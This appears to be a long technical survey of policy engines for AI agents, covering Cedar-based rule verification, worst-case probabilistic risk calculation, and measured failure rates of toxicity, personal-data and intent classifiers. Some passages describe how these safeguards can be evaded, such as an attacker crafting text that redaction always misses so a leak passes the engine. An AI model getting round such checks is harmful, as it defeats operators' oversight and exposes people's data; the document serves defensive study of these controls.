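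A rule drafted by a model may also need a classifier to label its inputs. AWS's tool translated the bank's ban on Social Security numbers into Dogwood only once, but the finished rule calls a classifier for every dispute filing. Someone who approves such a rule is also approving a classifier and a threshold.

Google Cloud's semantic governance policies let administrators state in ordinary language what an agent may do. The system also checks whether each proposed tool call matches the user's original request. It must therefore interpret the rule every time it makes a decision, presumably with a language model, and there is no finished formal rule to inspect. Wang and colleagues found no production system that checked actions against the user's intent in this way, but their data stop in April 2026.

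### How missing facts change a deterministic verdict

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests how much a rule-based decision depends on its facts. The system decides whether an agent may use a third-party tool. The test used eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of them, which kept the original descriptions but hid harmful behaviour in the code. A solver evaluated the rules, which were written in a logic language, so the same facts should always give the same decision.

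The researchers gave the rules progressively more evidence, starting with the tool's description, then adding a record of the tool's requests to the operating system, its effects in a test environment, and an analysis of its source code.

| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 | 50% |
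| Plus operating-system requests | 5 | 0 | 81% |
| Plus observed effects | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 | 81% |

With only descriptions, the solver did no better than chance. Adding the record of operating-system requests ended the wrongful rejections but didn't increase the number of malicious tools the solver rejected. Analysing the source code caught one more malicious tool but brought back two wrongful rejections. One was of a harmless terminal program that could run commands and capture the screen. The analysis correctly identified these abilities, but the rules treated them as too dangerous.

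How the rules were applied mattered less. With the first three kinds of evidence, the solver, a hand-written scoring program and a language model all reached 88%. The test is so small that one tool changes the accuracy by about six percentage points, so the gap between 81% and 88% is a single tool. The drop to 50% involves several tools, which makes it stronger evidence of a real difference.

Ravindran and Deochake warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and that an incomplete fact can produce an incorrect decision. A false fact can do the same. One of their rules blocks an agent that reads sensitive data and then sends something over the network without authorisation. If a classifier labelled a customer list as not sensitive, the rule wouldn't apply.

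### Which rules need a classifier

Whether a rule needs a classifier depends more on which fact it tests than on the engine or the seriousness of the action. Even a rule about a million-dollar transfer may need only the amount and an approval record.

| What the rule is about | Example | Does it need a classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting | Only support staff may issue refunds | No, if the login system supplies the role |
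| Which tool or resource | The agent may read files only in the project folder | No |
| Amount or frequency | No more than five emails per session | No |
| Order of actions | A supervisor must approve before the payment | No, if the engine keeps a log |
| A fixed string or format | Block a specific command | No, though a pattern misses other ways of doing the same thing |
| The sensitivity of a document | Don't send confidential files outside the company | Only if no person or source system has labelled the files |
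| The meaning of free text | Don't send abusive replies | Yes, or a person must judge |
| The purpose of an action | Only do what the user asked for | Usually, unless the user has approved specific actions |

Personal data falls into more than one row. A pattern can match card numbers because they have a known length and a check digit, but it can't be used reliably to determine whether "the tall nurse on the third floor" identifies someone. A company that needs to block only card numbers can therefore use a pattern, while one that has promised to remove all identifying information needs a classifier or a human reviewer.

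Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction with files. A program can check exactly whether an agent is reading inside the project folder. Whether the agent needs to read a system password file to fix a website bug depends on the task and how the computer is set up. The operator can avoid that question by forbidding access to the file, but this also blocks the rare task that needs it.

Asking a person also avoids the classifier, and 15 of the 21 production systems in the survey ask the user to approve some actions while the agent is working. Wang and colleagues found that one coding task can produce dozens of approval requests, and argue that users end up clicking "OK" without thinking. Microsoft's toolkit can limit an agent's requests, for example to five a minute. It automatically denies any requests over the limit, so it may block an action that a person would have approved.

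## What proofs about the rules cover when an input is a guess

A program can prove how a set of written rules will behave on every possible input, which nobody can do for a large classifier. Cedar Analysis, an open-source toolkit from AWS, does this for rules written in Cedar, the language behind AgentCore Policy. Some of its proofs would hold even if a classifier that supplies scores to the rules returned random numbers, and none can show that the classifier will give an abusive message a high score.

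### Checking a rule against every request

Cedar Analysis checks a policy against all possible requests at once, while most teams test only sample cases, such as whether Alice can view a certain document. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains that a compiler translates the policy into a formula describing every request the policy would allow. A solver then looks for a request with a particular property. If it proves that the formula has no solution, no such request exists.

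*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives the example of an online learning site whose policy lets users take computer science courses at level 100. To check whether this policy denies every request, the solver searches for a request the policy allows. It finds one, in which Alice takes a level-100 course called Lean 101.

The same technique finds mistakes that are easy to miss when reading the rules. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule applies only to customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum. The author meant "or", and the rule as written can never allow a refund. In another, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while a second forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. In Cedar, prohibitions override permissions, so the first rule has no effect.

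Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy and report whether the new one is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each version allows something the other blocks. AWS gives the example of a photo-sharing app where owners can view their own files and everyone can view public images. A developer splits the rule into three shorter ones, including one that blocks access to private files. The analysis reports that the new version, though it looks equivalent, is less permissive because owners can no longer open their own private photos.

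Torlak used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to verify five analyses from a service inside AWS. Two of them test a single policy, one for whether it denies everything and the other for whether it allows everything. The other three compare two policies to test whether one allows everything the other does, whether they are equivalent, and whether they never allow the same request. The proofs establish soundness (if the analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every well-formed request) and completeness (if it reports a failure, a real request causes that failure). On eight sample applications, the median query took under 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications. AgentCore runs Cedar Analysis when an operator attaches policies to a gateway, and rejects the change if it detects an error.

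These proofs depend on some assumptions. Torlak trusts the solver without verifying it. The production service runs a translation of the verified program, and AWS tests the translation against the original every day. The analysis also assumes that every user, course or category named in a policy or request has a record. Torlak writes that without this assumption, missing records could violate nearly all the properties worth checking.

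### A score as an arbitrary number

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore gives each tool parameter a type, such as text, whole number, decimal, or true/false. If a developer passed a toxicity score to the rules as an ordinary parameter, it would be a decimal, like a price. The solver would consider every value a decimal can take, with no information about which texts produce which values.

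In the formula D(x) = R(a(x), s(x)), the solver works only on R. It can prove statements of this form:

for every a and every s: if R(a, s) = allow, then Q(a, s)

Here Q is some property of the looked-up fields and the score. The shop with the broken kettle could use this to check three claims about the calls its engine allows.

| Claim about every allowed call | Provable from the rules? | What the claim still depends on |
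|---|---|---|
| The refund is at most $200 | Yes | The amount field matches the actual payment |
| The reply scored at most 0.8 for abusiveness | Yes | The engine received the classifier's actual score |
| The reply is not abusive | No | Every abusive reply scores above 0.8 |

The first claim holds for every value of s, which is a good reason to put the most important limits in rules about looked-up fields. The third claim is about the text x, which doesn't appear in R, so the shop needs separate evidence that abusive replies score above 0.8.

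Comparing two rule sets has the same limitation. Suppose an operator lowers a violence threshold from 0.7 to 0.65, as in AWS's LOG_ONLY example. If the score were an ordinary decimal field, the analysis would report that the new rule is less permissive, because only the old one allows a score of 0.68. But both rules block the same messages, because Guardrails never returns a score between the two thresholds. Now suppose AWS replaces the violence classifier and the operator leaves the rule alone. The analysis would report that the rule sets are equivalent, even if the engine had started blocking messages it used to allow.

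Cedar Analysis may not work on AgentCore's guardrail rules at all. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* says plain Cedar can't express these rules, which need a clause from Dogwood. Cedar's tools can't analyse Dogwood's conditions about session history, even though, as InfoQ reports, the interpreter turns each one into an ordinary Cedar field before the decision. The tools might not be able to analyse conditions on classifier scores either.

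Losing the analysis matters because rules about history are easy to get wrong. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, a rule caps an agent's transfers at $5,000 by adding up completed transfers. If the agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once, all three go through because none has finished when the engine checks the others. Adding up requested transfers instead would stop the third. The fault doesn't involve a classifier, and tests that send transfers one at a time would miss it.

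### Rare violations and correct rules

Suppose the shop has proved that its engine blocks exactly the calls a classifier flags. The classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable calls. The agent makes 1,000,000 calls, of which 0.1% are violations.

| | Total | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Acceptable calls | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

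Of the 10,940 blocks, 950 are correct, or about 8.7%, although the rule works exactly as proved. In general, if v is the share of calls that are violations, d the share of violations the classifier catches, and f the share of acceptable calls it wrongly flags, then

share of blocks that are correct = v·d / (v·d + (1 − v)·f)

Better detection hardly helps here. Even if the classifier caught every violation, only 9.1% of blocks would be correct. Cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct blocks to 48.7%. These rates are made up for illustration.

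The shop might block a call only if two such classifiers both flag it. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of acceptable calls, or about 100, but about 90% of violations. About 90% of blocks would then be correct. But if the second classifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, only 8.7% of blocks will be correct, as with one classifier. The solver could prove the same things in both cases, because the rule is the same.

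### Two messages that each pass

Dependence between inputs also matters when a rule depends on several texts. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a company forbids its agent to call an outside service if the call draws on any message that refers to XYZ Corp. A user sends the agent unreleased revenue figures for "Project Horizon", then asks it to turn them into a press release for an investor call. Neither message names XYZ Corp. A classifier estimates a 0.45 probability that the first message refers to the company and a 0.25 probability that the second does.

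If the engine tests each number against a threshold of 0.5, both messages pass and it allows the call. But the policy forbids the call if *either* message refers to XYZ Corp, and the chance of that is higher than 0.45 unless the second message refers to the company only when the first does.

If the two are independent, the chance that neither message refers to XYZ Corp is 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.4125, so the chance that at least one does is 0.5875. If nothing is known about how they are related, that chance can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70. It is 0.45 if the second message refers to the company only when the first does too, and 0.70 if they never both do, because the two chances then add up.

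For n messages with chances p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

- if independent: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)
- if the relationship is unknown: at least the largest of the chances, and at most their sum or 1, whichever is smaller

Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose applying the threshold once, to the combined risk. With a threshold of 0.5, the engine would then block the press-release call. They treat this decision as correct, and it is if the engine assumes independence or the worst case. But both messages are about the same figures, so if one is sensitive, the other may well be too. The true combined risk could then be close to 0.45, and allowing the call would be consistent with the threshold.

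The gap grows with the number of messages. Ten messages that each have a 0.1 chance of being sensitive would all pass a threshold of 0.5. The chance that at least one is sensitive is about 0.65 if they are independent, and anywhere from 0.1 to 1 if the relationship between them is unknown. Wrongful blocks add up in the same way. An engine that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will stop about 9.6% of harmless tasks with ten messages each, if the errors are independent.

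This arithmetic works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities. AgentCore's violence score measures severity, so the arithmetic can't give the combined risk of two messages that score 0.4 and 0.2.

### Calculating the risk of a whole task

Solko-Breslin and colleagues built a system that calculates the combined risk each time an agent proposes an action. In their example, an agent has to send a file to an outside vendor. The agent redacts the sensitive data in a.txt, joins the result to b.txt, copies the joined file and sends the copy. The engine has to decide whether that copy is too likely to contain sensitive data.

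**Measuring the tools.** An engineer tests the redaction tool on N examples with known answers and counts k failures. The observed failure rate k/N could be too low by luck, so the engineer uses the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion:

u = F⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, N − k)

F⁻¹ is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative distribution function, and α is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. With α at 0.05, a tool that never fails gets a bound of about 3% after 100 tests and about 0.3% after 1,000. The test examples have to resemble the files the agent will handle, or the bound may be wrong by any amount. A calibrated classifier supplies a range for the chance that each file is sensitive.

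**Following the data.** The system describes the agent's steps in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. A copied file is sensitive if the original was. A joined file is sensitive if either part was. A redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed. In the example, a.txt has a 0.9 chance of being sensitive, b.txt has a 0.2 chance, and redaction has a 0.1 chance of failing. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the steps become:

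redacted = a × fail

sent = redacted + b − redacted × b

**Finding the worst case.** The chances 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 don't determine how often the three facts occur together. The system therefore considers every way of distributing probability over the possible combinations that is consistent with those chances, and finds the one that makes a leak most likely. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The maximum in the example is 0.30, and one distribution that reaches it is:

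| Probability | a.txt sensitive | Redaction fails | b.txt sensitive | Sent file sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 0.2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.1 | no | no | no | no |

If the three facts were independent, the risk would be 0.272. A company that blocks at 0.30 or more would block this action under the worst-case calculation but allow it if it assumed independence. The difference can be much larger. If an agent redacts the same file twice with a tool that fails 10% of the time, the chance of two failures would be 1% if the failures were independent. But a tool that misses a name on the first pass will probably miss it on the second, so the true chance may still be about 10%.

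The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so the exact calculation soon becomes too slow to run while an agent waits. The researchers replace it with a semidefinite program, which tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. The example has six facts, counting the intermediate files, so the program uses a 7-by-7 table with 28 distinct entries instead of 64 combinations.

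The faster calculation can overestimate the worst case but can't underestimate it. Every distribution produces a valid table of pairs, so the program covers all the distributions that the exact method does. It also includes some tables that no distribution could produce, which can only raise the maximum. If the result is below the company's threshold, the exact worst case must be too. This proof about the combined risk holds only if the ranges for the individual facts are right.

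### What the benchmarks measured

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on recorded tasks from Intercode (197 tasks using computer commands) and ATBench (377 tasks using various tools), and on six problems about leaks in cryptographic software. The Intercode tasks didn't send data anywhere, so the researchers added a final step that shared the output.

They compared the method with three others. The first applied a fixed threshold to each input, as an ordinary policy engine does. The second, a Monte Carlo simulation, ran each task 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, assuming independence. The third was Praline, an earlier system that also handles dependent inputs. On Intercode, they found:

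| Method | Violations blocked, risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.5 | Risk limit 0.8 | Lowest share of blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on each input | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| Monte Carlo | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The new method did nearly as well on ATBench, where it again blocked every violation and at least 98.3% of its blocks were correct. It was also faster than Praline on both sets, averaging 221 milliseconds against about 1 second on Intercode and 303 milliseconds against about 7 seconds on ATBench. It was slower than Praline on the cryptographic problems, at about 1.9 seconds against 0.3.

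These results don't show that the method would stop real leaks. The researchers generated the classifier and redaction probabilities for Intercode and ATBench at random instead of running a real classifier on real files. They counted a task as a violation if the exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. The semidefinite program can't underestimate that risk, so apart from small numerical errors, it was bound to block every violation. It also rarely blocked anything else, which is more informative because it means the program's estimates were close to the exact ones. The researchers left out Intercode and ATBench tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact calculation would have been too slow. The results therefore don't show how close the estimates are on longer tasks.

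The comparison with fixed thresholds is still useful, because a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the gap. The researchers tried nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the one with the best overall trade-off for each test. On Intercode at a risk limit of 0.5, even that threshold let through about three in ten of the tasks whose worst-case risk was too high.

The first Monte Carlo test makes assuming independence look worse than it is. The simulation drew each probability at random from its range, whereas the worst-case methods could use the top of the range. When the simulation also used the top in a later test, the share of violations it blocked rose from 60.0% to 95.8% at a limit of 0.2 and from 63.6% to 93.9% at 0.8, so most of the original gap at those limits seems to come from the choice of probabilities. At a limit of 0.5, the share rose only from 70.2% to 83.0%, so assuming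 independence still made the simulation underestimate risk considerably.

Assuming that inputs are independent can also make an engine too strict. The researchers ran a version of the Intercode tasks in which all the files tended to be sensitive together. This lowers the chance that at least one is sensitive, because the risks overlap. The simulation ignored the overlap, and at a limit of 0.2 only 60.6% of its blocks were correct. The semidefinite program accounted for it, and 98.2% of its blocks were correct. An operator who knows how the inputs are related can therefore avoid many wrongful blocks, but needs evidence of the relationship, such as several files coming from the same folder.

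### Long tasks and hostile inputs

The worst-case approach becomes less useful as tasks get longer. When an agent combines many files, each with a small chance of being sensitive, the upper bound on the risk can reach 1 even if the true risk is low. The engine would then block the task or send the user another approval request.

The system also needs a description of what each tool does to sensitive data. A copy command is easy to describe, but agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can describe in advance. Even some of the simple Intercode commands were ambiguous, and the researchers had to model them by hand.

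A more serious limitation is the assumption that attackers can't influence when a tool or classifier fails. The researchers model an attacker who can give the agent instructions and data, and who knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates. They suggest the assumption would be reasonable if the classifier sees only text from trusted sources, or if its developers have trained it to withstand the changes an attacker could make. They don't test whether either condition is realistic.

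For an agent that reads email or web pages, the first situation often won't apply. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past the classifier can keep using it, and it might get through every time, even if the failure rate measured on ordinary text is 1%. Considering every possible relationship between the inputs doesn't help, because the calculation still relies on the 1% rate.

In the file example, suppose an attacker writes the sensitive passages in a.txt so that the redaction tool always misses them. Redaction then fails with probability 1 instead of 0.1, and the worst-case risk of a leak rises from 0.30 to 1. The engine would still calculate 0.30, so a company that blocks files only when the calculated risk is above 0.5 would send the file.

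## Experiments on what toxicity, personal-data and intent classifiers get wrong

Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate risk from a measured error rate for each classifier. Researchers have measured such rates for toxicity, personal-data and intent classifiers, but the rates vary greatly with the text. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, missed 26% of the toxic comments in one test set and 53% of the hateful posts in another. The rates also depend on what the people labelling the test set count as toxic or personal.

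### Toxicity: training on annotators' judgments

A developer builds a toxicity classifier by collecting comments, having annotators label them, and training a model to predict the labels. The score estimates how those annotators would have labeled a new comment. Under one common definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude enough to make you leave the discussion, and people disagree about which comments are that rude.

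The best-known errors involve dialect. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive than other tweets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the later research. Part of the problem was the labels, because annotators called fewer tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. A 2022 study found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

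*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the bias persists in toxic-bert, a widely used open model. On average, the model scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These averages don't show how many harmless messages a rule would block, since the scores for both dialects could be below the threshold.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured wrongful flags directly in *Lost in Moderation*. In 2024 they sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, using four sets of text with equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. The table shows results for two of the sets. Civil Comments contains long comments whose abuse is mostly open, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and indirect hostility.

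| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: toxic missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

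Every service missed more hateful posts in SBIC, where a post may contain no offensive words. But some of the misses probably come from the threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless post from SBIC, OpenAI's service scored the hateful one higher about 81% of the time, yet it classified only 67% of posts correctly. A lower threshold would probably have caught many more hateful posts but also wrongly blocked more harmless ones. Operators largely have to find a good threshold themselves, because most of the vendors gave little guidance.

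The researchers also replaced words for minorities with words for the majority group in otherwise identical sentences. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service, and "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. With that increase, a harmless sentence that scored 0.10 with the majority word would score 0.34, and a rule that blocks scores above 0.2 would stop it. Words for Latinx people tended to lower the score, which could let more abuse through. In the most extreme result, from a partly machine-written dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 items about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

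Some of the errors are debatable. Two of the researchers reviewed 928 wrongful flags and 1,086 misses by hand. Depending on the service, they thought 2% to 13% of the flagged items labelled harmless were actually hateful, and 7% to 12% of the missed items labelled hateful were not. So a classifier that matched the dataset's labels perfectly would still make some decisions that a careful reader would reject.

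These services may have changed since 2024, but newer systems have similar problems. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two recent multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. They used cases that share wording but differ in what the speaker is doing, such as a slur used as an insult and the same slur used with pride. They measured how well each system ranked the hateful cases above the harmless ones, and compared this with how accurately individual native speakers classified the same cases. The systems scored below the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but were still close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

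Sabadin and colleagues also found that a system can appear to treat a language fairly because it performs poorly in that language. If a classifier flags almost nothing in Arabic, it wrongly blocks little Arabic text, and an operator who monitors only complaints about blocks will see no problem.

### Personal data: fixed patterns and learned recognition

Some personal data, such as card numbers, has a fixed form. A program can find a possible card number by its length and test it with the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes, while 1234 5678 9012 3456 gives 64 and fails. Anyone can verify the result, which doesn't depend on the language of the message.

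A checksum can't show what a number is for. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector from Cisco that uses the surrounding words. Under the paper's definition, "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" contains no card number, while a number that someone calls their card number counts even if it fails the checksum. A checksum alone would get both cases wrong. Names and addresses have no checksum, so a detector for them must rely on context or on lists of known names. A learned detector typically scores each word or word fragment for each category, then joins neighbouring words or fragments that score above a threshold into a single finding.

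A detector's developer decides what its categories mean. Hsu and Berlin defined 12 kinds of identifier, and a language model, GPT-5 Mini, applied the definitions to about 1.12 million training examples. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, limit the eight categories of OpenAI's detector mostly to details of private individuals. Cisco's detector flags a company's switchboard number, which OpenAI's is meant to ignore. An operator who writes "block phone numbers" therefore gets a different rule with each detector. Changing OpenAI's definition requires further training.

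Definitions of personal data can also change a test result more than any improvement to the model. Hsu and Berlin scored the same outputs against two sets of labels for the same text. Cisco's detector found 92% of Social Security numbers under Cisco's labels but 24% under the original ones. The original labels count many strings without context as personal data, such as the supposed passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!". Cisco's labels seem more sensible here, but Cisco was testing its own product. Two language models that judged a sample of the disputed items disagreed with Cisco in about three cases out of ten.

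Uppala (2026) tested OpenAI's detector independently in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* and found that it does much better on data with a regular form. On English customer-support messages, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) was 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. On invented medical text, it found 82% of the personal data, but only 32% of what it marked was personal data according to the labels. Uppala counted a detection as correct only if it covered exactly the right characters, so some of these errors would do little harm.

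*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. One of them, Microsoft's Presidio, combines fixed patterns with a conventional name-recognition model. It found 7% of the most sensitive items, such as a person's religion or diagnosis, while two large language models found 74% and 77%. Few of these items have a format that a pattern could match. Presidio also found 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of an identity number, while the language models found 78% and 84%. The language models may do less well on real records, where people don't always state such things as plainly as in generated text.

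A rule that blocks only "highly sensitive" data also requires judging how sensitive the data is, which even people find hard. Two annotators who checked a sample of the REDACT labels agreed on sensitivity 90.5% of the time, but the reported kappa of 0.25 implies that they would have agreed about 87% of the time by chance.

Scores also depend on the test. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.43 for Presidio on one set of invented text. Jha (2026) merged ten datasets with 48 types of personal data in *PIIBench*, where Presidio scored 0.14, the best result of any system tested.

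#### Uneven recall across languages and names

Hsu and Berlin compared detectors on card, Social Security and tax numbers that both sets of labels counted. They set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations per category. Cisco's detector found at least 97% of the numbers in six European languages, but about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's model found 41% in Hindi, 51% in Telugu, and between 54% (Dutch) and 88% (Italian) in the European languages. A card number has the same structure in any language, so much of the difference between languages probably comes from how well the models process the words around it.

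Building a detector for particular countries seems to help. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) reports that a detector designed for 13 locales found 60.5% of personal data, against 43.7% for language models without special preparation and 36.2% for name-recognition models. The comparison favours the new detector, because it covers more than 300 types of data and the name-recognition models cover only a few.

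Personal-data classifiers make mistakes with names even in English. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, an organisation, a mineral, a bacterium or a medical syndrome. They put each name into five short texts in which it could refer to a person or a thing. One text reads "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site", and its next sentence mentions a culprit who had been there for days. Adomite is a real surname that differs by one letter from adamite, a mineral. The table shows the share of names that two language models and Flair, a conventional name-recognition model, identified as personal.

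| Names | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Flair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 popular US first names | 99.6% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One letter from a place | 98% | 87% | 93% |
| One letter from an organisation | 65% | 59% | 83% |
| One letter from a mineral | 58% | 12% | 41% |

The test is deliberately hard. When the researchers showed 204 volunteers some of the names that models often got wrong, the volunteers recognised only about two thirds of them as people's names. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. But a detector that misses a surname such as Adomite may expose the same person in every message that mentions them, even if its average recall looks good.

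Most of these tests use invented text. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* tested a trained model on real reports of side effects from medicines and found that it left at least part of a name in 13 of the 71 reports that contained one. Recall alone would count these 13 reports as equally bad, but expert reviewers judged that one leak identified a person directly, two did so indirectly, and the other ten, such as a pair of initials, weren't enough to identify anyone.

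### Intent: choosing from the operator's list

An intent classifier assigns each request to one of the intents on a list the operator has written. Nearest-example matching turns the operator's sample messages and each new message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the intent of the closest samples. A trained classifier learns from labelled messages, usually many for each intent. A prompted model is a general language model that receives the list of intents in its instructions and picks one.

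*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares all three methods on 893 questions about flights and 5,500 everyday requests. The everyday set covers 150 intents and includes 1,000 requests that match none of them.

| Method | Flight questions | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest example, five samples per intent | 28.1% | 64.2% |
| Nearest example, all the training data | 86.2% | 75.1% |
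| Trained classifier (RoBERTa) | 95.9% | 89.1% |
| Prompted model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 84.1% | 88.5% |

With five samples per intent, nearest-example matching did worse on the flight questions than always answering "flight", which would have been right about 71% of the time. Developers who write only a few sample messages for each intent, as they might in NeMo Guardrails, could get similarly poor results. The trained classifier was the most accurate, but it can't handle a new intent without retraining. When the researchers trained it on half of the 150 intents and tested it on the other half, it got every request wrong because it could only answer with labels it had seen. The prompted model scored 94% on both halves with no training.

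Some of the prompted model's errors on the flight questions involve requests with two purposes, such as asking about a flight and its price together. The dataset has its own combined labels for some of these requests, and Claude Haiku often gave a plausible combination that wasn't the official one. This would be an error for a policy engine even if the model had understood the customer, because a rule that tests for one label won't match another.

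Requests that match none of the listed intents are a bigger problem. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) explains that a classifier trained only on known intents has no label for "none of these", so the system has to infer it from the classifier's uncertainty. Rodrigues and Vas included examples of such requests in RoBERTa's training, but it still recognised only 58.1% of them, compared with 85.6% for Claude Haiku. RoBERTa assigned one of the 150 known intents to each of the roughly 420 requests it missed. In the shop with the broken kettle, the classifier might label a request to leave a parcel with a neighbour as a change of address, and the engine would then apply the rules for address changes.

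Claude Haiku had better recall but wrongly rejected more requests. The published scores imply that it rejected about 160 of the 4,500 requests that matched a known intent, while RoBERTa rejected about 10. Its typical response time was 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. Rodrigues and Vas didn't report how well nearest-example matching recognised requests that matched no known intent. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) describes a related method that learns boundaries around groups of known examples and rejects whatever falls outside them.

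An operator can also combine a small classifier with a language model. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), the classifier handles requests when its confidence is high and passes the rest to the language model, which chooses among the most likely intents or rejects the request. This saves time, but the language model can't correct the classifier's high-confidence mistakes.

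These tests measure whether a system recognises what a request is about, which is easier than recognising a malicious purpose behind an ordinary request. Hostile users can also word messages so that any of these types of classifier misclassifies them.

### Why a reply scored 0.21

Suppose a rule blocks replies that score above 0.2 for abusiveness, and a polite reply about a kettle scores 0.21. If the classifier worked by matching each reply to the most similar stored sample, the operator could look up that sample and perhaps remove it. A commercial toxicity service usually gives the operator only the score. Google tells its customers that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy", according to Hartmann and colleagues.

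The operator can still experiment by hiding words and scoring the reply again. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, does this systematically. It is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the n words of the reply, and f(S) is the score when only the words in the set S are visible. The contribution of word i is:

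φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other words. Suppose only two words matter, "useless" and "kettle". The reply scores 0.05 with both hidden, 0.15 with only "useless" visible, 0.07 with only "kettle" visible, and 0.21 with both visible. Revealing "useless" raises the score by 0.10 if "kettle" is hidden and by 0.14 if it is visible, so its contribution is the average, 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.04 for "kettle", and the two contributions add up to the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.21.

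For a reply of 20 words, the exact calculation needs more than a million versions of the text, so practical tools estimate the result from a sample. Even with sampling, Hartmann and colleagues needed more than a million queries to analyse the errors in two of their test sets, and two of the services took two weeks.

Across many wrongful flags, identity words such as "gay" and "jews" were among those that raised the score most, while words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful posts get through. A vendor could use this pattern to look for better training data. But when the researchers examined errors one by one using the SHAP results, they marked 9% to 18% as "unsure", either because they couldn't tell whether the text was hateful or because they couldn't work out why the service had got it wrong.

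In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged a sarcastic comment about a politician who "sure enjoys looking down on us". SHAP sometimes attributed errors like this one to a single negative or political word. This shows which word raised the score, but not why the rest of the sentence did not lower it.

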